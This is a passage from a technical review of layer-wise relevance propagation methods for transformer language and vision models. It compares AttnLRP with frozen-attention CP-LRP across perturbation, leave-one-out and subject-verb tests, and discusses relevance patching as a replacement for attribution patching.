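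Lee and Millan Arias describe a rule for additions that splits relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If a sum of 3 and −1 has a relevance of 2, the terms receive 1.5 and 0.5, while the ε-rule gives them 3 and −1. These shares cannot explode, but the term that lowered the sum now has positive relevance, as in the counterexample of Bach and colleagues. With this rule, DynamicLRP would give different results from AttnLRP even if all their other rules were the same.

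Lee and Millan Arias checked their rules against the graphs of 15 text, image and audio models, including Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Mamba, a language model without attention. The rules, written for 47 operations, covered 31,440 of 31,465 nodes (99.92%). The missing nodes were 24 splitting operations in Mamba and one weight normalization in a speech model. Coverage means only that an operation has a rule. They tested the quality of the resulting relevance on only four models, none of which was a decoder-only language model like Llama.

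They also measured speed and memory on two image classifiers, the transformer ViT-B-16 and the convolutional network VGG16. The score is again the area between two perturbation curves.

| Model | Method | Iterations per second | Peak GPU memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | Gradient×Input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB | −0.003 |
| ViT-B-16 | AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB | 1.46 |
| ViT-B-16 | DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB | 1.46 |
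| VGG16 | Zennit | 29.41 | 1.4 GB | 1.69 |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB | 1.77 |

DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP on the transformer and slower than Zennit, a general LRP library for PyTorch, on the convolutional network. It needed about 65% more memory in both cases, which Lee and Millan Arias attribute to its keeping the whole graph. They tuned DynamicLRP to resemble AttnLRP on ViT-B-16, so the equal scores there show that it can reproduce another method's behaviour. For this test they skipped the softmax and passed relevance only through the values, so the result does not help settle the dispute about attention weights.

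### Passes and memory

LRP takes one forward and one backward pass per explanation, whatever the length of the prompt. Methods that remove one token at a time need a forward pass for every token, so a 4,096-token prompt takes 4,096 passes. Starting LRP's backward pass from the logits of several answer tokens at once gives the sum of their explanations. Explaining each answer token separately takes one backward pass per token.

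Memory is usually the limit, because the backward pass needs activations from every layer. Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only some layers' activations and recomputing the others during the backward pass. With 64 layers, for example, storing every eighth layer's activations and recomputing eight layers at a time keeps about 16 layers' activations in memory. This requires a second forward pass. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, according to LXT's documentation and a table in the AttnLRP paper, although the paper's text describes the growth as logarithmic.

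Even so, Achtibat and colleagues ran out of memory when they applied AttnLRP to long prompts in Llama 2-70B, on a machine with four GPUs of 40 GB each. Removing tokens one at a time is slow but needs no stored activations, and on the same machine it could handle the full 4,096 tokens. Achtibat and colleagues also could not use FlashAttention, a faster attention routine, because LRP needs the attention weights.

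Reduced numerical precision also saves memory. Achtibat and colleagues ran all their models in a 16-bit format and compressed Mixtral's linear weights to 4 bits. They did not measure how the lower precision affects relevance, and they list this as an open question.

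## Tests of the two treatments of attention

The way to choose between freezing the attention weights and passing relevance through them is to change the input and see which method's scores better match how the output changes, since neither compute requirements nor conservation is enough to decide.

Tests of this kind have given conflicting results, partly because there are several ways to measure a match.

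### Perturbation tests and leave-one-out scores

The main score in a perturbation test is the area between two logit curves, one from removing the least relevant tokens first and one from removing the most relevant first. With $N$ tokens, and $x^k$ the input after $k$ removals, the area under either curve is the average logit:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} f(x^k)$$

Suppose a four-token input has a logit of 8. Removing the most relevant tokens first gives logits of 8, 3, 1 and 0, with an average of 3. Removing the least relevant first gives 8, 8, 7 and 5, with an average of 7. The area between the curves is the difference, 4. A random order gives about the same average in both directions, so the area is near zero.

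The leave-one-out score (LOO) is the change in output when one input feature is removed:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

An input's leave-one-out (LOO) score is the drop in output when that input is set to zero. For a linear unit without a bias, this equals the relevance from the proportional rule. If the inputs contribute 6 and −2, removing the first changes the output from 4 to −2, a difference of 6. For a product such as 2 × 3, setting either factor to zero lowers the output by 6, so the LOO scores add up to 12, while conserved relevance must add up to the output, 6. A method that conserves relevance therefore cannot reproduce LOO scores exactly, and researchers compare the two by their correlation.

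LOO scores also don't account for redundancy. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 5 if it contains "superb" or "wonderful", and one review contains both. Removing either word alone doesn't change the classifier's score, so both words get a LOO score of zero, the same as an irrelevant word like "the". In a perturbation test, the classifier's score would drop once both words were removed.

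The result also depends on how one removes a token. The small head from the AttnLRP example has attention scores of 2 and 0, values of 1 and 3, and an output of 1.238. The table shows the LOO scores of its two tokens under three kinds of removal.

| Removal | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value to zero and keep the attention weights | 0.881 | 0.358 |
| Set the value and the score to zero | −0.262 | 0.358 |
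| Mask the token, so that the other gets all the attention | −1.762 | 0.238 |

The top row is exactly what CP-LRP assigns. The middle row is the effect of replacing the token's vector with zeros in a single head without biases. The first token has a negative score in the middle and bottom rows because the head would attend more to the larger value without it. AttnLRP gives the two tokens 0.335 and 0.179 when the relevance of each token's key and value is added. Both scores are positive, so AttnLRP also gets the sign of the first token wrong under masking, but its error is smaller than CP-LRP's.

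### The results of 2024

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP using perturbation tests on Llama 2-7B, with 4,000 samples per dataset. They removed a token by setting its embedding to zero. For IMDB movie reviews, they trained a single linear layer on top of the frozen model to classify sentiment, with 93% accuracy. For Wikipedia, the model predicted the next word after 512 tokens of an article.

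The question test checks whether the most relevant token lies in the correct answer. It was run on Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral 8x7B, with questions from SQuAD v2, a dataset of passages with questions. Flan-T5-XL has no router.

AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on every test, but part of the gain comes from its rules for gates and routers. The table separates the steps:

| Test | CP-LRP | AttnLRP's rules in attention only | Full AttnLRP |
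|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, IMDB, area | 1.72 | 2.09 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia, area | 7.85 | 9.49 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2, accuracy | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Attention accounts for about half of the total gain on Llama 2 (0.37 of 0.78 on IMDB and 1.64 of 3.08 on Wikipedia) and 43% of the gain on Mixtral. The case for passing relevance through the softmax is therefore weaker than a comparison of 0.96 with 0.50 suggests, but still substantial. On both Llama 2 datasets, changing only the attention rules raises the area by 21%, several times the standard error.

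CP-LRP did surprisingly poorly on Mixtral, finding the answer in 50% of cases, against 56% for plain Gradient×Input, which makes no correction for normalization or products. Freezing the gates and router, which Ali and colleagues never proposed, seems to hurt CP-LRP badly.

AttnLRP was not best by every measure either. The SQuAD test also calculates the overlap between the tokens with positive relevance and the answer's tokens, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. On Mixtral, AttnLRP scored 0.72, while AtMan, which suppresses one token at a time in the attention scores and measures the effect, scored 0.83. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the whole test assumes the model relies only on the answer's tokens, which is not quite true. The model also uses the question and the words around the answer, so a method that assigns relevance to them may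 be correct.

With the γ-rule, AttnLRP and CP-LRP scored close together on ViT-B-16 (6.19 and 6.06), and they were also close on larger vision transformers. On ViT-L-16 the scores were 7.17 and 6.97. On ViT-L-32, which cuts the image into larger patches, they were 6.06 and 5.99, a difference of less than twice the standard error of each score. The rule for the linear layers again mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. Replacing the ε-rule with the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's score on ViT-L-16 from 4.96 to 6.97.

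### Agreement with leave-one-out scores on BERT

In October 2025, Weiqiu You and co-authors reached a different conclusion in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. They used two BERT-base classifiers for movie-review sentiment, one for the short sentences of SST and one for the long reviews of IMDB. For each token, they computed a leave-one-out (LOO) score by masking the token so that no head could attend to it and measuring the change in the predicted logit. For each example, they calculated the correlation between these scores and each method's relevance scores, then averaged the correlations over the dataset.

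They also ran perturbation tests, removing single tokens on SST and blocks of 16 tokens on IMDB. The last row for each dataset gives the results of ranking the tokens by LOO itself.

| Data | Ranking | Correlation with LOO | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
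| SST | LOO | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | LOO | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

On SST, freezing the attention weights more than doubles the correlation with LOO. On IMDB the two methods are nearly equal, which You and co-authors suggest may be because tokens in longer texts are more correlated. The perturbation scores rank the methods differently, with AttnLRP slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP ahead on IMDB. On SST, AttnLRP is better at identifying the tokens that matter most, but CP-LRP is better at identifying those that matter least.

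LOO's perturbation scores are a reason for caution in using it as a reference. On IMDB, ranking tokens by LOO gives a difference of 3.14, less than half of what either LRP method achieves. A likely reason is redundancy, because a long review usually expresses its opinion several times. LOO measures the exact effect of removing one token, but it is a poor guide to which tokens matter together.

Masking does not obviously favour frozen weights, however. For a single head, a short calculation gives the LOO score of a masked token as

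$$\text{LOO}_i = \frac{a_i\,(v_i - o)}{1 - a_i}$$

The factor $a_i(v_i - o)$ is the slope of the output with respect to the score, and it also appears in AttnLRP's softmax rule. CP-LRP's share is $a_i v_i$. The reference therefore includes a token's effect on where the head attends, which CP-LRP leaves out. CP-LRP still agrees better with the reference on SST, which is evidence against the softmax rule.

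But the evidence does not isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP also changes how relevance is divided between the attention weights and the values. AttnLRP gives half to each, while CP-LRP gives all of it to the values. You et al. note this when they set up the comparison, but their summary attributes the gain to the softmax step. Testing a version that keeps AttnLRP's half rule and changes only the softmax rule would separate the two effects.

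### Freezing some layers and not others

You et al. also combined the two methods in one model, freezing the attention weights in some of BERT's 12 layers and using AttnLRP's rules in the others. This table shows some of their results, where "difference" is again the perturbation score.

| Layers with frozen weights | SST, correlation | SST, difference | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
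| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, freezing only layers 7 to 12 gives a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than freezing all layers. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. This conclusion fits the SST results, but on IMDB the highest correlation, 0.30, comes from freezing the first seven, eight or nine layers. Freezing only the last two lowers the correlation to 0.20 but raises the perturbation score from 6.36 to 6.67, so it hurts by the first measure and helps by the second.

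The perturbation scores on SST also vary erratically with which layers are frozen. Freezing layers 2 to 12 gives 0.98, and freezing layer 1 as well lowers this to 0.79, but freezing layer 1 alone raises AttnLRP's score from 0.83 to 0.87. AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP is much smaller than the drop from 0.98 to 0.79, so it is weak evidence that AttnLRP is better.

### Two explanations for the softmax error

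You et al. suggest two ways in which passing relevance through the softmax could go wrong. One occurs when all scores are equal and the softmax spreads attention evenly. They argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, even though the inputs might be close to zero and have negligible leave-one-out (LOO) scores. This argument applies to the older rules that pass relevance straight through the softmax or share the bias term equally. AttnLRP assigns no relevance to a score of zero and leaves that part to the bias term.

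The other is that the tangent is a poor guide when the scores are large and similar. They argue that the slope is then a weak indicator of which tokens matter, while removing one could have a large effect. In the small head, large scores cause almost the opposite problem. Adding the same number to every score changes their relevance but not the output, as shown earlier, and this effect is large when the scores are large. The softmax rule gives scores of 10 and 10 relevances of −2.5 and 2.5, both larger in size than the output of 2, but gives scores of 0 and 0 no relevance. This would lower the correlation with LOO wherever a head's scores are far from zero, though nobody seems to have checked how often that happens in BERT.

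### The order of multiplication

The half rule's result depends on the order of multiplication, a flaw unrelated to the softmax. You et al. show with a three-factor product that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation.

Let $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ and $x_3 = 4$, so that the output and its relevance are 24. In a network that computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the 24 is split into 12 for $x_3$ and 12 for the product $x_1 x_2$, which is then split into 6 for each of its factors. In a network that computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. The output and the gradients are the same in both networks, but the relevances of $x_1$ and $x_3$ are swapped.

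| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule, $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule, $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split among three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

AttnLRP's own rule for products of $N$ factors gives the third row, so treating the whole product as one operation would solve the problem in this case. You et al. suggest something similar for attention, merging larger blocks before propagating relevance, but did not implement it.

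Attention without a softmax outputs $QK^\top V$, and the model can multiply either pair first. Computing $(QK^\top)V$ gives the values half of the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each. Computing $Q(K^\top V)$ gives the queries half and the other two a quarter each. The split therefore depends on the order of multiplication as well as on what each contributes.

To measure the effect, You and co-authors trained a one-layer attention model without a softmax on MNIST digits, which they shrank to 14 × 14 pixels. They computed its output in both orders with the same weights. The model classified 85% of the digits correctly. The table shows the correlations between the pixel scores:

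| Method | Between the two orders | With LOO, one order | With LOO, other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

AttnLRP's scores for the two identical functions correlate at only 0.79, and neither set has any clear relation to LOO. Integrated gradients is invariant, since it depends only on the function, but its correlation with LOO is negative, so invariance is not enough to make a method agree with LOO. The poor results of both methods could also mean that removing one pixel at a time is a poor reference for this model.

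The experiment did not include CP-LRP, so it doesn't show that freezing is better. With $(QK^\top)V$, CP-LRP would freeze the product of queries and keys. $Q(K^\top V)$ has no attention matrix to freeze, so one would have to decide again which part counts as content.

The flaw matters less for ordinary language models. The softmax sits between the two products, so every standard transformer has to compute them in the same order. The flaw does matter for models with linear attention, such as EfficientViT, one of the vision models that *HiLRP* covers. Two programmers could implement the same linear-attention model, compute the products in different orders, and get different explanations.

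### Finding the subject of a verb

Another way to test attributions is to choose a task where the important token is known, instead of removing tokens. Arras and colleagues did this in February 2025 with about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences. In each sentence, at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number, as in "The books on the shelf are". The model has to use "books" rather than "shelf" to choose the right verb form. They explained the logit difference between the two verb forms and identified the subject with a parser.

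The table shows how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject, counting only sentences where the model chose the correct form. ALTI-Logit also divides a logit among tokens and treats the attention weights and normalization scales as constants, but it does not propagate relevance through the MLPs. The "gradient" column ranks tokens by the size of the gradient alone.

| Model | Frozen weights (LRP) | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Random |
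|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 | – | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 | – | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

The differences are modest on GPT-2 and large on Llama. ALTI-Logit is also far behind AttnLRP on Llama, though it is the best method on GPT-2. Two methods that freeze the attention weights do worse than AttnLRP on Llama, which suggests that the treatment of attention causes the difference. Llama's gated MLPs may also contribute, because AttnLRP uses the half rule for every product and the other methods may treat the gates differently. However, results also differ between BERT and GPT-2, which have no gates.

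One possible explanation is the special tokens that frame the input. Llama's input begins with a start-of-text token and BERT's with a classification token, while GPT-2's tokenizer adds neither by default. With frozen weights, relevance goes to whatever a head attends to, even if the head attends to that token only by default. In the example heatmaps of Arras and colleagues, ALTI-Logit gave Llama's start token high relevance, and CP-LRP did the same in the Mount Everest example of Achtibat and colleagues. If this is the cause, adding a start token to GPT-2's input should make the frozen methods worse. This would be easy to test, but Arras and colleagues do not report trying it.

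Arras and colleagues also checked whether relevance was positive on the subject and zero or negative elsewhere. Both LRP variants did worse on this test than random numbers. Positive relevance therefore doesn't single out the subject, even where the largest value usually does.

### Newer models

Some later work has compared or combined the two treatments. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studies models that take the activity of genes in a cell as input instead of words. It uses a perturbation test to choose the most faithful combination of LRP rules for each architecture. In STATE, a model of how cells respond to interventions, it also replaces AttnLRP's attention rules with frozen attention weights and compares the gene rankings from the two treatments. The correlation was 0.999 for what the paper calls same-cell relevance and 0.946 for all-cell relevance.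 The choice between them hardly matters for STATE, as with vision transformers.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, worked with Llama 3.1 8B and other recent language models. Their method, LTP, propagates a modified gradient backward and gives the three paths through an attention head adjustable weights that sum to 1:

$$g_{\text{head}} = \mu_Q\, g_Q + \mu_K\, g_K + \mu_V\, g_V, \qquad \mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1$$

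Here $g_V$ is the gradient through the values, and $g_Q$ and $g_K$ are the gradients through the queries and keys, including the softmax. The formula includes both treatments of attention as special cases, though other settings may work better. Setting $\mu_V = 1$ and the other two to zero gives the CP-LRP rule for attention. AttnLRP's rules amount to $\mu_V = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\mu_Q = \mu_K = \tfrac{1}{4}$, because the half rule applies once to the product with the values and again to the product of queries and keys.

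Jantsch and colleagues found that LTP ranked input tokens better overall on Llama 3.1 8B than every method they compared it with. They set the embeddings of the top tokens to zero, which should lower the probability of the correct next word, and then set all the others to zero, which should preserve it. On movie reviews, LTP's combined score was 30.2, against 11.9 for the next best method. On questions about a passage, it scored 74.8, against 72.4 for the runner-up, the average attention from the last token. These results show that a method with softmax propagation can do well on a newer model, but the comparison did not include AttnLRP or CP-LRP, so it does not show which of the two describes Llama 3.1 better.

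### Why the results differ

The studies differ in model, task and measure at once, but some pairs of results change only one of these, or nearly so.

| What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | BERT base, SST | LOO favours freezing (0.52 to 0.22); the perturbation test gives AttnLRP a tiny lead (0.83 to 0.79) |
| Task | BERT base | LOO favours freezing on SST; locating the subject favours AttnLRP (0.775 to 0.688) |
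| Model | IMDB, perturbation test | Llama 2-7B favours AttnLRP (2.09 to 1.72); BERT favours freezing (6.75 to 6.36) |
| Model | Subject–verb agreement | BERT and Llama 3.2 favour AttnLRP; GPT-2 favours freezing |

Much of the disagreement between the results comes from the choice of measure. Freezing has its clearest advantage in correlation with LOO, but the perturbation test on the same model and data does not confirm it. In that test, LOO ranks tokens no better than either LRP method, so a high correlation with LOO does not prove that an explanation is better. A correlation of 0.52 also leaves most of the variation in LOO scores unexplained.

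The second row of the table changes both the task and the measure, so it cannot show which one matters. The results are mixed for the argument that frozen weights suit tasks that mostly add up the content of words, while softmax propagation suits tasks where the model has to find the right word. The second row fits this argument, but GPT-2 has to find the subject just as the other models do, and freezing works better for it. AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on movie reviews with Llama 2, a task that should mostly involve adding up the content of words.

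The model must therefore matter as well. The IMDB results are not fully comparable, because one study removed single tokens and the other removed blocks of 16, but the subject–verb experiment used the same procedure throughout. None of the studies identifies which property of a model makes one treatment better. It may be how saturated the attention heads are, since AttnLRP loses half of the relevance to the bias term wherever a head attends almost entirely to one token. One could test this by measuring how concentrated the attention weights are in each model and checking whether this predicts which method does better.

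Experiments on vision models also raise doubts about the measures themselves. *HiLRP* compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that one common perturbation score, Faithfulness Correlation, was indistinguishable from noise wherever it was defined. Many modern vision models barely change their prediction when an important region is masked. Localization tests are too easy to score well on when the dataset contains large, centred objects, because a fixed blob in the middle of the picture gets a nearly perfect score for pointing at the object while ignoring the image. The area between perturbation curves, which Achtibat and colleagues used, is more informative on ViT-B-16, with scores from about 0 for random rankings to 6.19 for AttnLRP. But a difference of 0.13 on this scale is weak evidence about which rule describes attention better.

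### What would decide the question

A fair comparison would change only the attention rule. Both versions should use the half rule for gates, the same rules for normalization and linear layers, and the same prompts in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. Varying the weights $\mu$ from LTP would give settings between CP-LRP and AttnLRP, one of which might beat both. Setting $\mu_Q$ and $\mu_K$ separately would show whether queries and keys are equally useful. Each setting should be tested on several measures, with more than one way of removing tokens, because a win on one measure would not be conclusive.

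Removing tokens changes both where heads attend and what content they copy, so it mixes the two effects. A more direct test would run the model on two prompts that differ in one word and store the attention weights and values from each. Rerunning the original prompt with its original values but the other prompt's attention weights, one head at a time, would measure the effect of attending elsewhere. Using the other prompt's values with the original weights would measure the effect of copying different content.

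In the small head, replacing the attention weights with equal weights would show that the scores have an effect of −0.762 on the output. AttnLRP captures −0.210 of this effect and CP-LRP captures none of it. In a real model, one would compare AttnLRP's relevance for queries and keys with the measured effect across thousands of heads. If AttnLRP ranks the heads well, passing relevance through the softmax adds information that freezing the weights cannot, even if the token scores agree less well with LOO. If the ranking is close to random, AttnLRP's relevance for queries and keys is noise, and freezing the weights is the better choice.

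Arras and colleagues recommend synthetic tasks and models whose workings are known by construction as a further check. For example, one could build a small transformer that copies one of two words, with a third word determining which. A correct method should give that third word relevance. Such a model would not show how often real language models work this way, so the tests that swap activations in full-size models matter as well.

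## Relevance scores in place of gradients in attribution patching

Attribution patching multiplies each change in activation by a gradient. That gradient passes through normalization layers and GELU, where Gradient×Input is inaccurate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore introduced relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with the propagation coefficient $\rho$, the modified gradient that the LRP rules produce, and otherwise keeps the procedure the same.

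### The formula and the procedure

For a component $n$, an original prompt $x$, a patch prompt $x'$ and a score $L$, the two estimates are

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial L(M(x))}{\partial n}\right|_{n(x)}, \qquad \hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \rho_n(x)$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the patch prompt and store the activations of all components.
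2. Run the replacement model on the original prompt, store the same activations and compute the score.
3. Run one backward pass from the score. The gradient that arrives at each activation is $\rho$.
4. For each component, subtract the original activation from the patch activation, multiply the difference by $\rho$ entry by entry, and add up the products.
5. Average the results over all prompt pairs.

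This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, the same as attribution patching.

Suppose an attention head outputs (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 3) on the patch prompt, and its coefficients are 1.5 and −0.5. The activation changes by (−2, 2), so the estimate is −3 − 1 = −4. The head's relevance on the original prompt is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the same coefficients applied to the patch activation give 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, so the difference is again −4. If the patch activation were zero, the estimate would be −2.5, the negative of the head's relevance.

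Conservation guarantees less for patching than it does for explaining an input. In a model without biases, conserved relevance over the whole residual stream at one layer adds up to the score, so the estimated effect of setting that whole stream to zero is exactly minus the score. When the patch uses activations from another prompt, the estimates need not add up to the difference between the two prompts' scores, because the coefficients are computed on the original prompt and may not suit the other prompt's activations.

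### Frozen scales and halved products under a patch

How well the rules work depends on how the patch changes the activation. Take a score that normalizes a vector of two numbers and reads off the first:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

At (3, 4), the scale is 5, the score is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096). Freezing the scale at 5 gives the coefficients (0.2, 0) instead. The table compares the estimates from the gradient and from these coefficients with the true change for five patches.

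| Patch activation | True change | Gradient | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | −1.2 | −0.768 | −1.2 |
| (0, 4) | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
| (3.1, 4) | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| (3, 0) | 0.4 | 0.384 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Patching to (−3, 4) flips the sign of the first entry but leaves the length at 5, so the frozen scale is still correct. The gradient is too small because the curve is steeper between the two points than at the start. Patching to (6, 8) doubles the vector, and the normalization cancels the doubling. The gradient accounts for this, but the frozen scale does not. In the fourth row, the second entry affects the score only through the scale, so its estimated effect is zero when the scale is frozen.

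If $r$ is the scale at the original activation and $r'$ the scale at the patch activation, the frozen estimate exceeds the true change by

$$f(x')\left(\frac{r'}{r} - 1\right)$$

The error is zero if the patch leaves the scale unchanged or if the score after the patch is zero, as in the second row. If the patch raises the scale by 10%, the error is 10% of the score after the patch, however small the true change is. Freezing the scale therefore suits large patches that change a vector's direction, while the gradient is better for small patches and for those that mainly change its length. Freezing should work better for pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of two names, since the same words probably give vectors of similar length.

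The half rule for gated MLPs also works for some patches but not others. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, the gradient with respect to the two factors is (3, 2), and the half rule reduces it to (1.5, 1).

| Patched factors | True change | Gradient | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| (0, 3) | −6 | −6 | −3 |
| (4, 3) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| (4, 6) | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The half rule is correct when the patch sets both factors to zero, which is the case conservation describes. If the patch changes only one factor, the product is linear in that factor, so the gradient is exact and the half rule gives half of the effect. In a gated MLP, the same earlier component often feeds both the gate and the content, so its patch can fall anywhere between these cases. The error compounds with depth. If a component's influence passes through three gated MLPs and reaches only one factor in each, the half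 rule shrinks its estimate to an eighth, while a component that writes directly to the output keeps its full estimate.

### The indirect object experiment

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on indirect object identification, with 100 prompt pairs from three sentence templates. For each pair, they used it to estimate the effects of patching the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and ran activation patching on the same components for comparison.

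Their list of rules includes freezing the attention weights, but they did not apply that rule in the experiments. Attention kept its ordinary gradient, including the part that flows through the softmax to the queries and keys. In GPT-2 and Pythia, whose MLPs have no gates, the method therefore differed from attribution patching only in the rules for normalization layers and GELU. For Qwen2 and Gemma 2, whose MLPs are gated, they added the half rule. The results do not show whether freezing the attention weights helps, and the method they tested does not conserve relevance in attention heads.

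The table gives the Pearson correlation of each estimate with activation patching, where 1 means that the two are exactly proportional.

| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
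| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The average correlation over the eight models rises most for MLP outputs, from 0.48 to 0.93. For the residual stream, it rises from 0.61 to 0.84.

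For attention outputs the average rises from 0.82 to 0.91, but nearly all of the gain comes from GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. In the other six models attribution patching already averages 0.95, and RelP raises this to 0.96. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that analyzing the gradients in self-attention more closely and choosing rules more carefully could improve the estimates for attention.

The RelP paper explains the failures of attribution patching with two observations that Neel Nanda, one of its co-authors, had made when he introduced the method. First, activations in the residual stream are large, so patching them is a large step, and LayerNorm makes the score nonlinear over that step. Second, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small works as a kind of second embedding, with an output that depends mostly on the token at its own position. Swapping two names should therefore change that output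 a great deal, and attribution patching's linear approximation is least reliable for large changes. RelP's estimates at this layer were visibly closer than attribution patching's to the results of activation patching.

A correlation near zero, such as the 0.006 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, does not necessarily mean that every estimate is bad, because the Pearson correlation is very sensitive to outliers. Suppose four components have true effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the estimates are exactly right. The correlation is 1, but adding a fifth component with a true effect of 0 and an estimate of 10 lowers it to −0.45. One layer with a large false estimate may therefore be enough to produce a very low value. The correlation also does not depend on the overall scale of the estimates, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were twice the true effect. This makes it a reasonable measure of how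 well the estimates rank components, but not of how well they match the size of each effect.

RelP may be less accurate on larger models. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, it still improves on attribution patching, but its correlations with the true effects are only 0.55 to 0.62, so its estimates account for 30% to 39% of the variance in those effects. Gated MLPs alone do not explain this, since Qwen2-0.5B also has them and its correlations are above 0.92. With no larger models and only one template task, the results cannot show whether model size or something specific to Qwen2-7B is responsible.

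### Against integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement

Attribution patching is a weak baseline, since integrated gradients (IG) was already a more accurate replacement for it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with IG on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using the sparse autoencoders and procedure from an earlier study by Samuel Marks and co-authors. The sentences had three structures, each with a second noun between the subject and the verb or close to it, as in "The athlete that the managers like" and "The secretaries near the cars". They used 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to evaluate them.

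For each method, they kept the components whose scores exceeded a threshold and measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuit. Lowering the threshold gives larger circuits, so each method produces a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. They did this for circuits of sparse features and circuits of neurons. They left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early components often respond to specific words that may not occur in the held-out sentences.

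RelP was about as faithful as IG with 10 steps on the feature circuits, and more faithful on the neuron circuits. It was also more faithful on feature circuits without the error nodes of the attention and MLP autoencoders. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream badly damaged the model's performance. A better attribution method cannot fix this, because the features do not contain the missing information.

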